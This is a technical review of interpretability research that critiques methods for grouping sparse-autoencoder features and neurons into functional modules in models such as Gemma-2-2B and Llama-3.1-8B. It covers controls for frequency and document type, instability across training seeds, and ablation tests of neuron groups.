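Suppose one lobe contains 70% of the common features and 30% of the rare ones, and a feature's direction shows only whether it is common. A classifier would then predict the lobe from the direction with 70% accuracy without learning anything about code.

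To rule out frequency as the explanation, a researcher could sort the features into narrow frequency bands and shuffle the labels only within each band. The shuffled data would keep any agreement that comes from frequency, so if the real score were still higher, something else would have to explain the difference. This control would not rule out mixing, absorption or document type.

### Removing document type

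To test for a shared "code" direction, a researcher could average the model's activations over code tokens, subtract the average over all other tokens, and scale the result to length 1. Calling this direction *v*, the next step is to remove it from every feature:

$$d_i' = d_i - (d_i \cdot v)\,v$$

The researcher would then retrain the classifier. In the invented example with the shared direction, accuracy would fall to about 50%. If accuracy stayed near 80% in Gemma-2-2B, a single code direction couldn't explain the lobes, whether that direction came from the model or the SAE. If accuracy fell only partway, the researcher could remove the next most useful direction and repeat, to see how many directions the match depends on.

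A fall to 50% would show that the lobe's features have only one direction in common, which is much simpler than a functional region. It wouldn't show that the lobe is meaningless, because the model may well use the "code" direction.

The effect of document type on co-firing needs a separate control. A researcher could calculate phi using only blocks of code, then only blocks of chat, and so on, and average the results. Two features that each fire slightly more often on code but are otherwise independent would then have a phi of zero. If the same lobes still appeared, something other than the mix of documents would have to explain why their features fire together. The document types would need to be fairly narrow, since "code" can include Python, web pages and configuration files.

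Bhalla and colleagues use a method that doesn't need document labels. They write $s_i = 1$ if feature *i* fires and $s_i = -1$ if it doesn't, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

$h_i$ accounts for how often feature *i* fires. $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly features *i* and *j* are linked once all the other features are taken into account. If a loop feature and a bracket feature fire together only because both accompany a general code feature, each should be linked to the code feature but only weakly, if at all, to the other. Grouping features by *J* would therefore remove the effect of frequency and many indirect links. But it can account for document type only if the dictionary has features that represent document type.

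### Looking for a gap

To distinguish clusters from a continuum, a researcher could plot how far each feature in the test set lies from the classifier's boundary. Two separate clusters should give two humps, while a continuum should give a single hump or a flat stretch. The plot should leave out the training features, because training fits the boundary to separate them.

The accuracy alone gives a rough idea of the plot's shape. If the lobes are equally large and their distances follow bell curves of the same width, an accuracy of 80% puts the centres of the curves about 1.7 standard deviations apart. Two such curves add up to a single hump unless their centres are more than 2 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an accuracy above 84%. So the Gemma result, as far as it can be read from the graph, suggests no dip between the lobes along this axis. But a classifier with more training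 data might find a better axis, and real distances may not follow bell curves.

The galaxy-scale estimate of clustering by Li and colleagues compares the features with a smooth Gaussian cloud of the same overall shape. It rules out such a cloud, but it relies on the distances between close neighbours, which mostly reflect small-scale structure. Families of split features would give the same result, and so would a thin curve with no gaps, so the estimate doesn't show that there are two or three large clusters.

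### Building data with a known answer

None of these controls can fully separate what the model does from what the SAE does, because nobody knows the model's true features. Artificial data can, because its features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates activations from features that are correlated, arranged in hierarchies and packed in superposition. Its standard version has 16,384 features with random directions (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026).

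A researcher could test the lobes by training an SAE on the artificial activations, grouping the learned features by co-firing, and trying to predict the groups from the learned directions. The true directions are random, so an SAE that recovered them perfectly would give an accuracy of about 50%. Any accuracy well above that would come from the SAE mixing, absorbing or splitting features. Repeating the test with different numbers of active features would show whether an SAE that uses too few can produce a match as strong as the one in Gemma-2-2B.

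Bhalla and colleagues built a similar benchmark for curved concepts, with 48 known shapes such as circles, spheres and spirals. Running the lobe tests on it would show how strong a match these shapes can produce. A network with random weights would be another useful comparison, because it has learned nothing about code or conversation.

Artificial data can reproduce an effect only if it includes the causes of that effect. To test the effect of document type, a researcher would have to give each artificial block a type, such as code or chat, and make every feature somewhat more likely to fire in one type than in the others. The researcher could then add a weak direction for each type to the activations and measure how much of that signal ends up in the learned features.

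## Repeating the grouping with other models, dictionaries and methods

Researchers can also test the lobes by changing part of the analysis, such as the model, dictionary or clustering method, and checking whether similar groups return. How much this shows depends on what they change. If they run a new model on the same mix of documents, a code group may return because of that mix. If they apply a new clustering method to the same dictionary, the results will still include any mixing or splitting that the SAE introduced.

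In 2024, before the Gemma study, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI saw signs that features lay in two separate subspaces. If those subspaces were perpendicular, they would be divided much more sharply than the Gemma lobes, though the division might not be between code and English. Later studies mostly looked for more than two groups.

### Parcels from 26 layers

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, grouped the features of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B-IT, a larger Gemma that Google trained to follow instructions. They call their groups parcels, after the regions neuroscientists divide the cortex into. For Gemma-2-2B they used GemmaScope dictionaries for all 26 layers, with 16,384 features each, or about 426,000 in total, whereas the lobes come from layer 12 alone.

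Sun and colleagues also used questions and answers from benchmark datasets instead of documents from The Pile. They averaged each feature's activation over each sentence of an answer. For the Gemma models, they kept only features that fired on more than 3% of sentences, and dropped those that responded too evenly to everything. The parcels therefore leave out both the rarest and the most general features.

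Each remaining feature has a profile of responses to the sentences. The clustering compresses these profiles and assigns feature *j* to the parcel *p* with the lowest cost:

$$J(j,p) = 1 - \cos(z_j, \mu_p) + 0.01 \sum_{\ell} r_{p,\ell}\,|\ell - \ell_j|$$

Here $z_j$ is the feature's compressed profile, $\mu_p$ is the parcel's average profile, $\ell_j$ is the feature's layer, and $r_{p,\ell}$ is the share of the parcel's features in layer $\ell$. The last term penalizes distance between layers. If half of a parcel's features are in layer 12 and half in layer 20, a feature from layer 12 is on average 4 layers away from them, so its penalty is 0.01 × 4, or 0.04. The feature still joins if its responses match that parcel better than any nearer one by more than the difference in penalties.

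Parcels concentrate in neighbouring layers partly because the formula favours it. Duplicate features may be another reason. A direction in the residual stream can persist from one layer to the next, so several dictionaries can each learn a version of the same feature. Those versions fire on the same sentences and will probably land in the same parcel. A parcel of 50 features could then contain ten distinct features, each learned by five dictionaries.

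### How a language model helped to choose 270

For Gemma-2-2B, Sun and colleagues tried 10, 20 and so on up to 300 parcels, and gave each number *k* a score:

$$C(k) = 0.4\,\text{Gap}(k) + 0.3\,Q(k) + 0.3\,[1 - R(k)]$$

Gap is the gap statistic, which compares the clustering with data that have no clusters. *Q* measures how specific and accurate the written descriptions of the parcels are, and *R* measures how many descriptions overlap. Each of the three is rescaled so that the lowest value among the candidates becomes 0 and the highest 1. The score peaked at 0.771, with 270 parcels.

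A language model wrote the descriptions, rated them and judged which ones overlapped, so 60% of the score depends on a language model's assessment of model-written text. Sun and colleagues say they used these ratings only to choose a level of detail, not to validate the parcels. Three people also checked a sample of 60 descriptions without knowing the expected answers.

The rescaling makes the peak hard to interpret. If the average rating of the descriptions varied only between 0.70 and 0.72, that small difference would count as much as one between 0 and 1. The peak also depends on the range of candidates, which starts at ten and so excludes a single group or two or three broad lobes, and 270 is close to the upper limit. The number is probably best understood as a convenient level of detail for describing the model.

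### Which checks are independent of the clustering?

Sun and colleagues took the ten sentences that activated each parcel most and measured their similarity with a separate text-embedding model. The average similarity was 0.638 within parcels and 0.433 between them. The test statistic, 36,585, is the highest possible with 270 parcels, so similarity must have been higher within than between parcels for all 270.

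That result is less impressive than it looks, because features are grouped into a parcel when they respond to the same sentences. The sentences that activate a parcel most should therefore resemble one another almost by design. A single feature for country names would pass the same check. Benchmark datasets also tend to have fixed formats, so two answers from one dataset may look alike even when their topics differ. A stricter test would have compared each parcel's sentences with others from the same datasets.

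Predicting parcel activity on new data is a better check. Sun and colleagues set aside 40 datasets and used up to 500 examples from each. For each example, the embedding model picked the ten parcels whose descriptions fitted it best, and a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, estimated how active each parcel would be. These estimates matched the measured activity better than estimates for random groups of features or groups based on neurons, and better than estimates made from keywords alone.

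The activity was measured in Gemma rather than inferred from another language model's output, and random groups are the right kind of baseline. So the parcels respond to recognisable kinds of text, beyond the examples used to describe them. But the check can't show that the boundaries between parcels are in the right places. For example, the descriptions of "Country Identification" and "Geographic Retrieval" could predict activity well even if those two parcels belonged together.

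Sun and colleagues matched parcels in different models by their descriptions, using text similarity for 40% of the matching score and GPT-OSS-20B's judgement for the other 60%. They then reported that matched parcels were much more likely than random pairs to have identical or partly similar functions, but this result was almost guaranteed because they had chosen the pairs for their similar descriptions.

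On held-out sentences, the activity of a parcel in one model also predicted the activity of its match in another, much better than it did for random pairs. This test is more informative because the matching did not use the correlation between the two parcels' activity. But two parcels with descriptions about countries will both respond when the models read about countries. Individual features with similar descriptions might correlate just as well, so the result doesn't show that the models divide their features along the same lines.

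### Steering the parcels

To change a parcel's activity, Sun and colleagues add the decoder directions of its features to the residual stream in each feature's own layer:

$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell} + \gamma \sum_{f} m_f\, d_f$$

Here $m_f$ is the highest activation of feature *f* in their data, and the sum covers the parcel's features in layer $\ell$. They set γ to 0.5 to strengthen a parcel and to −1 to suppress it. Suppression subtracts each feature's highest activation even where the feature is inactive, so it differs from ablation. If a parcel has many features in one layer, this could move the model's activations well outside their usual range.

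The experiments tested whether parcels matter for particular capabilities, such as causal reasoning or verification. Suppressing the parcels linked to a capability lowered the probability of the correct answers on its datasets more than suppressing unrelated parcels did. But Sun and colleagues had chosen the links partly by steering each parcel and measuring how much the answers changed. This measurement made up about a quarter of each link's score, so some difference was to be expected.

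In another experiment, they strengthened each parcel and checked whether the model's answers moved closer to the parcel's description. They tried several strengths and kept the highest score for each example, which biases the result upwards. With four strengths and purely random differences, the best of the four would beat the original answer 80% of the time. They also left out examples in which the answer didn't change.

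Their largest reported gain was in refusals. They compared cases in which Gemma-2-2B refused a harmful request with cases in which it complied, then steered the parcels that differed most. On AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, the model's refusal rate rose from 38.3% to 98.6%. The combined directions in those parcels clearly affect refusals, but showing that the grouping itself helped would require a comparison with the same number of features, picked one by one for the same contrast and steered just as strongly.

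Parcel activity also helped to predict brain activity in people listening to stories. The average correlation was 0.407, compared with 0.367 for the best of the other representations the team tested. The 270 averages therefore retain useful information about the text, but they could do so without being the model's working parts.

It is still unclear whether the lobes would reappear. A parcel for checking facts or identifying countries is much narrower than a lobe, and Sun and colleagues don't report whether the parcels combine into broad groups for code, dialogue and science. Both studies used GemmaScope dictionaries with about 16,000 features at layer 12. If they used the same one, a researcher could easily check whether features that share a parcel also tend to share a lobe. If they do, part of the pattern persists when the text, counting unit and clustering method change.

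### Grouping neurons without a dictionary

Neurons can be grouped without an SAE. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the neurons of three instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, into modules. The method sorts the neurons and the input texts at the same time, so each module consists of a set of neurons and a set of texts on which those neurons are especially active. Every neuron and every text belongs to exactly one module.

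Let $A_{ij}$ be the average size of neuron *i*'s activation on text *j*, after adjusting for differences in scale between neurons. If module *k* has neurons $U_k$ and texts $S_k$, the method looks for *K* modules that maximise the product of two quantities:

$$\xi = \frac{\sum_k \sum_{i \in U_k,\, j \in S_k} A_{ij}}{\sum_k |U_k||S_k|}, \qquad B = \frac{K}{\sum_k \frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}$$

ξ is the average activation inside the modules, and *B* rewards modules of similar size. Suppose there are 200 neurons and 200 texts. Two modules with 100 of each give *B* = 10,000. If one module has 190 of each and the other has 10, *B* falls to about 199. The uneven division would need about 50 times the average activation to get the same score, so it's no surprise that the modules come out roughly balanced.

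The algorithm, IterD, starts from an ordinary clustering such as k-means. It moves each neuron in turn to the module that gives the highest score, then does the same with the texts. It repeats both steps until nothing moves. At that point no single move can improve the score, though a very different division might still score higher.

Yu and colleagues compared IterD with five standard methods, including k-means and spectral clustering. They used the score itself and a second test, in which a logistic regression predicts the category of a text, such as mathematics or translation, from the average activity of each module. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter model, with the best of the five methods in each case:

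| Modules | Score in millions, best baseline | Score in millions, IterD | Accuracy, best baseline | Accuracy, IterD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.9 | 20.8 | 72.6% | 74.3% |
| 15 | 2.1 | 11.3 | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| 20 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 78.9% | 81.4% |

IterD should score highest, because it is the only method designed to maximise the score. With ten modules, most of its lead over k-means comes from balance. *B* is 54% higher, while the average activation inside the modules is only 5% higher. The accuracy test is fairer, since IterD doesn't use the categories, but its lead there is only two to four percentage points. Several quite different groupings evidently carry most of the same information about the category of a text. None of the baselines divided the neurons at random, so the comparison doesn't show how much of that information depends on careful grouping.

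Spectral clustering, the method used to find the Gemma lobes, did worst, with an accuracy of only 49.1% for ten modules. Yu and colleagues first merged the neurons into 10,000 small clusters for the slower baselines, which may have put spectral clustering at a disadvantage. Even so, changing the algorithm changed the groups a great deal with the same model and texts.

Programming, mathematics and writing appeared as modules in the 3-billion-parameter model whether Yu and colleagues set the number of modules to 10, 15 or 20. Some broad modules were replaced by narrower ones at higher numbers. With 20 modules instead of 10, modules for debugging and for software and systems replaced "Algorithmic Programming", and creative, formal and professional writing replaced a general writing module. With five modules, mathematics and code shared one module, which drew more on deeper layers than a module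 for information retrieval did.

That combined module is the closest match to the Gemma lobes in any of these studies. It comes from another family of models and from neurons instead of features, so an SAE can't have created it, but the choice of text could have. Yu and colleagues took a balanced sample of categories, including mathematics and coding, from a collection of instructions. Any method that groups neurons by the texts that activate them would probably find the contrast between those two categories and the rest. The module's recurrence at 10, 15 and 20 is weaker evidence than a new sample would be, because all three divisions use the same activations.

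The module names come from a language model's summaries of the texts that activate the modules most. Like the lobe names, they therefore describe only when the neurons are active.

### Retraining a group

In an earlier study, *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) grouped larger parts of three related models, Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna, and then tried training those parts. Their modules are components of the model's weights, not groups of neurons. They pruned the models, removing some weights, to estimate how much each component matters for each of many multiple-choice datasets. They also listed the cognitive skills that each dataset requires, such as memory or social understanding. From these two sets of data, they built a network linking components that matter for similar skills, and used the Louvain algorithm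 to divide it into communities.

Each community had its own mix of skills. But when Bhandari and colleagues grouped the skills in the same way, the groups didn't match standard categories from cognitive science, such as memory or language. The model may organise its skills differently, or these categories may poorly describe what multiple-choice questions require.

The team then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on datasets that call for a particular set of skills. They trained only the community linked to those skills in one condition, a random set of components of the same size in another, and the whole model in a third. Training the matching community changed the weights most, but the resulting models were not clearly more accurate than those with the random set trained. Training the whole model gave the highest accuracy.

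If a community were the only part of the model able to support its skills, training it should have worked better than training random components. It did not, which counts against that strong version of specialisation. The result is weaker evidence about where the model carries out a skill before the extra training, because fine-tuning tests only which components can learn, and other components may be able to learn the skill or adjust their output to help.

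### A new seed gives a partly new dictionary

All the SAE studies depend on features that might have been different if training had started from different random weights. A number called the seed sets these weights, and changing it alone can produce a different dictionary.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired the features of the two dictionaries to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, only 42% of about 33,000 features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, 30% were shared.

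Adding SAEs trained from other random seeds increased the share of features with a match, but slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in one dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features still had clear meanings. Larger dictionaries overlapped less. SAEs trained with the older sparsity penalty overlapped more than those that keep only the *k* largest activations.

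In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on layer 7 of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. This is much higher than the shares Paulo and Belrose found, but the model was different and the test was easier, because only the decoder directions had to match.

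The type of SAE used in GemmaScope did somewhat better in the same test. With 29 to 58 active features per token, a range that includes the lobe dictionary's 41, about 62% of features were stable and 3 to 5% were unstable. If Gemma-2-2B behaves like GPT-2, most of the features in the lobes would probably reappear if the SAE were retrained with a new seed.

The unstable features also seem to matter less. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and more often responded to surface details such as fragments of words. Gerasimov and colleagues also removed features from the rebuilt activations, taking out four unstable features for every stable one to allow for the difference in frequency. Removing the unstable ones still damaged the model's predictions much less.

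The unstable features from different runs pointed in different directions but occupied much the same subspace, so they were not random. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features shared a plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly but represented the plane with different directions in each run.

A group could therefore reappear in another SAE even if many of its features did not. Suppose one SAE describes a small subspace for code with ten features, and a second SAE describes it with ten different mixtures of those features. Few of the features would match, but both sets would fire mainly on code and occupy the same part of the activation space. The results make this plausible for the Gemma lobes, though Gerasimov and colleagues studied the subspace of unstable features rather than groups based on co-firing.

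The features an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens, all at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where the lobes come from. With 5 million tokens, only 2% of features closely matched those of the largest run, and with 50 million, 29% did. Yet the SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the largest run, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that about 8% of features were still unstable even after 10 billion tokens of training.

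### The same dictionary on slightly different text

Even with a fixed dictionary, the set of active features can change more than the meaning of the text does. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel". Adding up to five adjectives typically turned off between 20% and 60% of the features active on the noun, with larger losses for longer phrases. If each word simply contributed its own features, the adjectives would have added a few and left the noun's features active.

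Many of the losses may come from only small changes in the activation. In Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, around 80% of the lost features that had been active in earlier layers were close to their firing threshold on the noun itself, and few were strongly suppressed.

This instability is a bigger problem for groups based on single tokens than for the lobes. A feature needs to fire only once in a block of 256 tokens to count, so losing it on one noun often makes no difference. Broad topics also seem to survive. When Bolik and colleagues grouped 30,000 snippets from The Pile by the overlap in their active features, they found sensible neighbourhoods, such as one about political meetings. They didn't change the seed or cluster the features, so their results don't show whether a group of features would stay together.

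### Repeating the lobe analysis itself

None of these studies recomputed the Gemma lobes with another seed, dictionary size, layer or corpus. Their results give reasons to expect that the code, dialogue and scientific-text groups would or would not reappear, but they don't test this directly.

Repeating the grouping with another GemmaScope dictionary would not change the seed, because every SAE in the collection started from the same one. Paulo and Belrose learned this from the Google DeepMind team that made the collection. If two of these dictionaries give similar groups, the shared seed could be part of the reason. Testing the effect of the seed requires training a new SAE.

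The features in the new lobes would not correspond one-to-one with those in the old ones, so comparing labels only for matched features would leave out the least stable part of the dictionary. A better comparison would run both dictionaries on the same new documents and calculate the share of each lobe's features that fires in each block. If the code lobe reappears, its activity should rise and fall with the old code lobe's from block to block. This should hold within code and within prose as well as across the whole corpus, because any two groups of features that fire more on code would rise and fall together across a mix of code and prose.

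The harder test would be to keep the same model and dictionary but change the corpus, for example to one with much less code or with equal amounts of many kinds of prose. If the first split still separated code and mathematics from English, the proportions of text in The Pile would be a less likely explanation for that split.

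## Switching groups off to see what they do

A group of features could reappear with every new seed, dictionary and corpus and still have little effect on what the model writes. Measuring that effect requires an intervention. Several studies separate finding groups from testing them more cleanly than the parcel experiments did, but none of them tests the lobes.

### Necessity, sufficiency and a fair control

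Suppose a researcher suspects that a group of neurons makes the model write "are" after "the parents" and "is" after "the parent". The researcher can remove the group and check whether the model still prefers the right verb. If the preference disappears, the group is necessary for it. The group is sufficient if the preference survives when the researcher keeps the group and removes the other neurons.

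Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, put both results on one scale. Let *m* be the gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong verb. With *m* measured in the full model, with every neuron removed, with only the group kept, and with only the group removed, they calculate

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{kept}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m_{\text{removed}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

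If the gap is 4 in the full model and 0 with every neuron removed, a group that gives a gap of 3.8 when only it is kept has a faithfulness of 0.95. If the gap is 0.2 without the group, its completeness is 0.05. A perfect group scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. In Llama-3.1-8B, a group of about 200 neurons came close to those scores. But Arora and colleagues picked those neurons for their estimated effect on this one task, so the result doesn't show that the model uses them together on other tasks.

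A group can fail either test and still be part of the mechanism. Removing it changes nothing if the model has a backup, and keeping only that group isn't enough if it depends on other neurons.

Removing a neuron can mean setting it to zero or to its average over a dataset. Arora and colleagues mostly use the average, because zeros may produce activations unlike any the model normally has. If a neuron stays near 3 on all text, setting it to zero could damage a prediction even though the neuron carries no information about it. For a code group, the choice of dataset would also matter. Setting the neurons to their averages over code would preserve the signal that the text is code, while using averages over all kinds of text would remove much of that signal.

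The tests also need a control group of equal size, because removing enough of any part of a model will harm it. Even a large effect doesn't show that a group is specialised. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used independent component analysis, which neuroscientists use to separate overlapping signals in brain scans, to find groups of neurons. Masking certain key groups, usually less than 2% of the neurons, seriously impaired the models, while keeping less than a tenth of the neurons was enough to match the original performance. *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (2025) applies the same idea to making models smaller. The key neurons clearly matter, but if losing a group harms everything, that group serves the whole model rather than a particular function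 such as code.

### Grouping neurons by their influence

Shilov and colleagues looked for groups without choosing a task in advance. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, half from educational web pages and a quarter each from Wikipedia and mathematical web text. They added roughly half a million prompts from smaller sources, including 246,000 from computer code.

For each prompt *x*, they took the token $\hat{y}$ that the model thought most likely to come next and gave every neuron a score:

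$$a(x) = \left| h(x)\, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y} \mid x)}{\partial h(x)} \right|$$

Here *h* is the neuron's activation, and the derivative measures how quickly the log probability of $\hat{y}$ changes as *h* changes. Their product estimates how much zeroing the neuron would lower that log probability. With an activation of 2 and a derivative of 0.3, zeroing would lower it by about 0.6, which would multiply the probability by 0.55. The absolute value is taken so that neurons that make $\hat{y}$ less likely also count. The estimate assumes a straight-line relationship between *h* and the log probability, so it can be inaccurate for large changes.

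As a check, Shilov and colleagues tried to recover neurons in one layer that Feucht and colleagues had already tied to arithmetic. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 17 of the 28 known neurons for plain addition and 14 of the 15 for questions about weekdays.

They then kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, 150 neurons per prompt, and linked pairs that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict. The Leiden algorithm divided this graph into groups at six resolutions. Two neurons therefore share a group if they tend to matter for the same predictions, whereas two features can share a lobe just by firing in the same passages.

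Shilov and colleagues set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which ranked near the top on more than 20% of prompts, and discarded groups of more than 128 neurons. They tested the remaining groups on new prompts using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D(p \,\|\, q)$, where *p* and *q* are the model's probabilities for the next token before and after an intervention. The divergence is zero when the probabilities don't change. If the model was certain of one token, a divergence of 0.2 means that the token's probability fell to 82%, and 0.7 means that it fell to about half.

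Let *C* be the group and *S* some or all of the layers that contain its neurons. A group passes on a prompt if it meets three conditions:

- Necessity: zeroing the group's neurons in *S* gives $D(p \,\|\, p^{-C}) \geq 0.7$.
- Layer necessity: zeroing every neuron in *S* except the "always on" ones gives $D(p \,\|\, p^{-S}) \geq 0.7$.
- Sufficiency: zeroing every neuron in *S* except the group and the "always on" ones gives $D(p \,\|\, p^{C|S}) \leq 0.2$.

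Testing whether a group of neurons is sufficient for a prediction is informative only if the prediction depends on the layer they are in. If the layer's neurons contribute nothing, removing nearly all of them is harmless, and any group left in place would look sufficient.

A group that passes the sufficiency test accounts only for what the neurons in certain layers contribute to a prediction, because the neurons in all other layers and attention throughout the model keep working. That contribution may be a small part of how the model reached the prediction.

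### Six neurons for the word after "an"

One of the groups makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Given "Diagnostic services play an", the model's first choice is "essential", with a probability of 75%. Switching the group off changes the first choice to "crucial".

The group passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7% of them end in "an". This shows that the group is specific to the article, but not that the model relies on the group whenever "an" appears. So Shilov and colleagues also drew 8,000 prompts that end in "an", whether or not the group had passed on them, and intervened on six of the group's neurons, each in a different layer.

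| Intervention in the six layers | Median divergence |
|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 |
| Remove all neurons except four "always on" ones | 3.15 |
| Keep only the six and the four "always on" neurons | 0.053 |

If a model had been certain of the next token, a value of 4.99 would mean that the probability it gave that token fell below 1%, while 0.053 would mean it fell only to 95%. Keeping ten of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers therefore preserves nearly everything those layers contribute to the choice.

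Removing six random neurons had almost no effect, but this is a weak control because six neurons picked from 86,016 will usually have little to do with any given prediction. Removing six influential neurons from other groups would be a stricter comparison.

Shilov and colleagues also tried all 64 ways of keeping or removing the six neurons, on 100 prompts where the group had passed, with the other neurons in those layers switched off. With all six present, the average divergence was 0.06. Removing any single one left it between 0.06 and 0.07, so a researcher testing them one at a time would have concluded that none mattered. Keeping only the neuron in layer 14 reduced the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, but two others can replace it. Removing three of the six raised the divergence to 2.20.

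Other groups have less redundancy. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### One prompt in ten

At least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of the held-out prompts. The share was 8.7% when a single group had to pass across four or more layers together, and 3.3% for twelve or more.

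The baseline comes from a separate, smaller experiment. Shilov and colleagues took the groups found with one million prompts and shuffled neurons between them within each layer, so every group kept its size and its layers, and every neuron appeared as often as before. This is a much stricter baseline than picking neurons at random, because nearly all the shuffled neurons are influential somewhere. The real groups explained 9.94% of prompts and the shuffled ones 2.91%. The shuffled groups probably explained some prompts because one powerful neuron, like the one for copying, can be enough even when the rest of its group is irrelevant.

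The same experiment also bears on the lobes. Shilov and colleagues repeated the procedure with the most active neurons instead of the most influential ones, and those groups explained only 2.72% of prompts, slightly fewer than the shuffled groups. This may be partly because the most active neurons are often the wrong ones to choose, however they are grouped. The comparison with the lobes is also loose, since neurons at a single token are very different from features over 256 tokens. Still, the result suggests that units which are active together don't necessarily work together.

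### Mostly phrases, seldom topics

To see what the groups do, Shilov and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6-terra, choose a label for each of the 5,281 groups from one resolution that had passed on at least ten held-out prompts. They gave it examples of each group's prompts, with the predictions before and after the group was removed.

| What the groups do | Share of groups | Share of explained prompts |
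|---|---|---|
| Complete common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppress or adjust particular tokens | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting, including code syntax | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Promote a topic's vocabulary | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Complete parts of words | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |

A typical phrase group makes "each" more likely only where "each other" is about to appear. One suppression group makes the word "fraction" less likely. There are few grammar groups, but they are often active because every text needs agreement and articles.

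The topic groups, for subjects such as football or abstract algebra, look most like small lobes. They make up 9.0% of the groups but cover only 3.0% of the explained prompts. The groups at this resolution explain 5.7% of all held-out prompts, so topic groups explain less than 0.2% of them.

The labelling instructions class programming and markup syntax as formatting rather than as a topic, and their formatting examples are narrow, such as closing an HTML tag or completing a LaTeX command. If these examples are typical, much of what a model does with code may come from many small, specialised groups. Some might also be useful outside code, as when a group that closes parentheses in Python does the same in an essay. The "code lobe" would then be a fair summary of which features tend to be active in the same documents, but not a unit that the model uses.

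The study can't establish that, because its method was very unlikely to find a broad region even if one existed. The 128-neuron limit is about 0.03% of the neurons in the 30 layers, whereas the code lobe contains roughly half of the features in its dictionary. The tests also require a large change in one prediction. A group that made code-like tokens slightly more likely at every position could matter a great deal over a whole program but fail the test on every prompt. Measuring influence at one token probably also favours groups for phrases, which is what Clarke and colleagues got when they counted co-firing by token.

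Shilov and colleagues also found that the groups were sensitive to the data and the resolution. Code supplied only about 2% of the prompts, and none of the added sources was aimed at everyday conversation. The team measured and removed neurons only at the last position of each prompt, so they would miss a group that reads two numbers at earlier positions and adds them later. Leiden puts each neuron in only one group, so it could split up any broad group that shares neurons with others.

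The 3.0% is also uncertain because the labels come from a language model. The model was instructed to consider "topic" after nearly all the more specific labels, which may have reduced the number of topic groups. Shilov and colleagues treat the labels as illustrations that may be wrong or too broad. They have no explanation for about 90% of prompts, but they don't take this as evidence that those predictions lack a small group of neurons behind them.

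### Groups for "China" and "capital city"

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, the model in which the lobes were found. They used a dictionary of 16,384 features for each layer and short prompts such as "The capital city of China is", each preceded by three worked examples.

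They built a graph for each prompt:

1. In each layer, keep every feature that is among the five most active on at least one token.
2. Link two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens have a correlation above 0.9.
3. Drop features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus, because these are too general.
4. Treat each connected piece of what remains as a candidate module.

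The correlation threshold is easier to meet than it sounds because a prompt has only a few dozen tokens. Two features that fire on "China" and on nothing else in the prompt have a correlation close to 1, whatever they do in other texts. The method therefore groups features that respond to the same word or phrase. As with the parcels, some of these may be duplicates from different layers.

Deng and colleagues zeroed each module in turn, and usually only two or three changed the prediction much. From these they hand-picked the ones that seemed to represent a country or a type of fact. The effects fit those roles well. With every module intact, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Without the China module, the top answers were Madrid, Warsaw and Rome, all capitals of other countries. Without the module for capitals, the top answers were "the", "China" and "Beijing".

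The team then removed one module and amplified another, raising each of the second module's features by a fraction of that feature's highest recorded activation. With the China module off and the Nigeria module amplified, the model answered "English" to a question about China's language. The team counted a swap as successful if the model gave the answer for the amplified module. The test questions were worded differently from the prompts used to build the modules.

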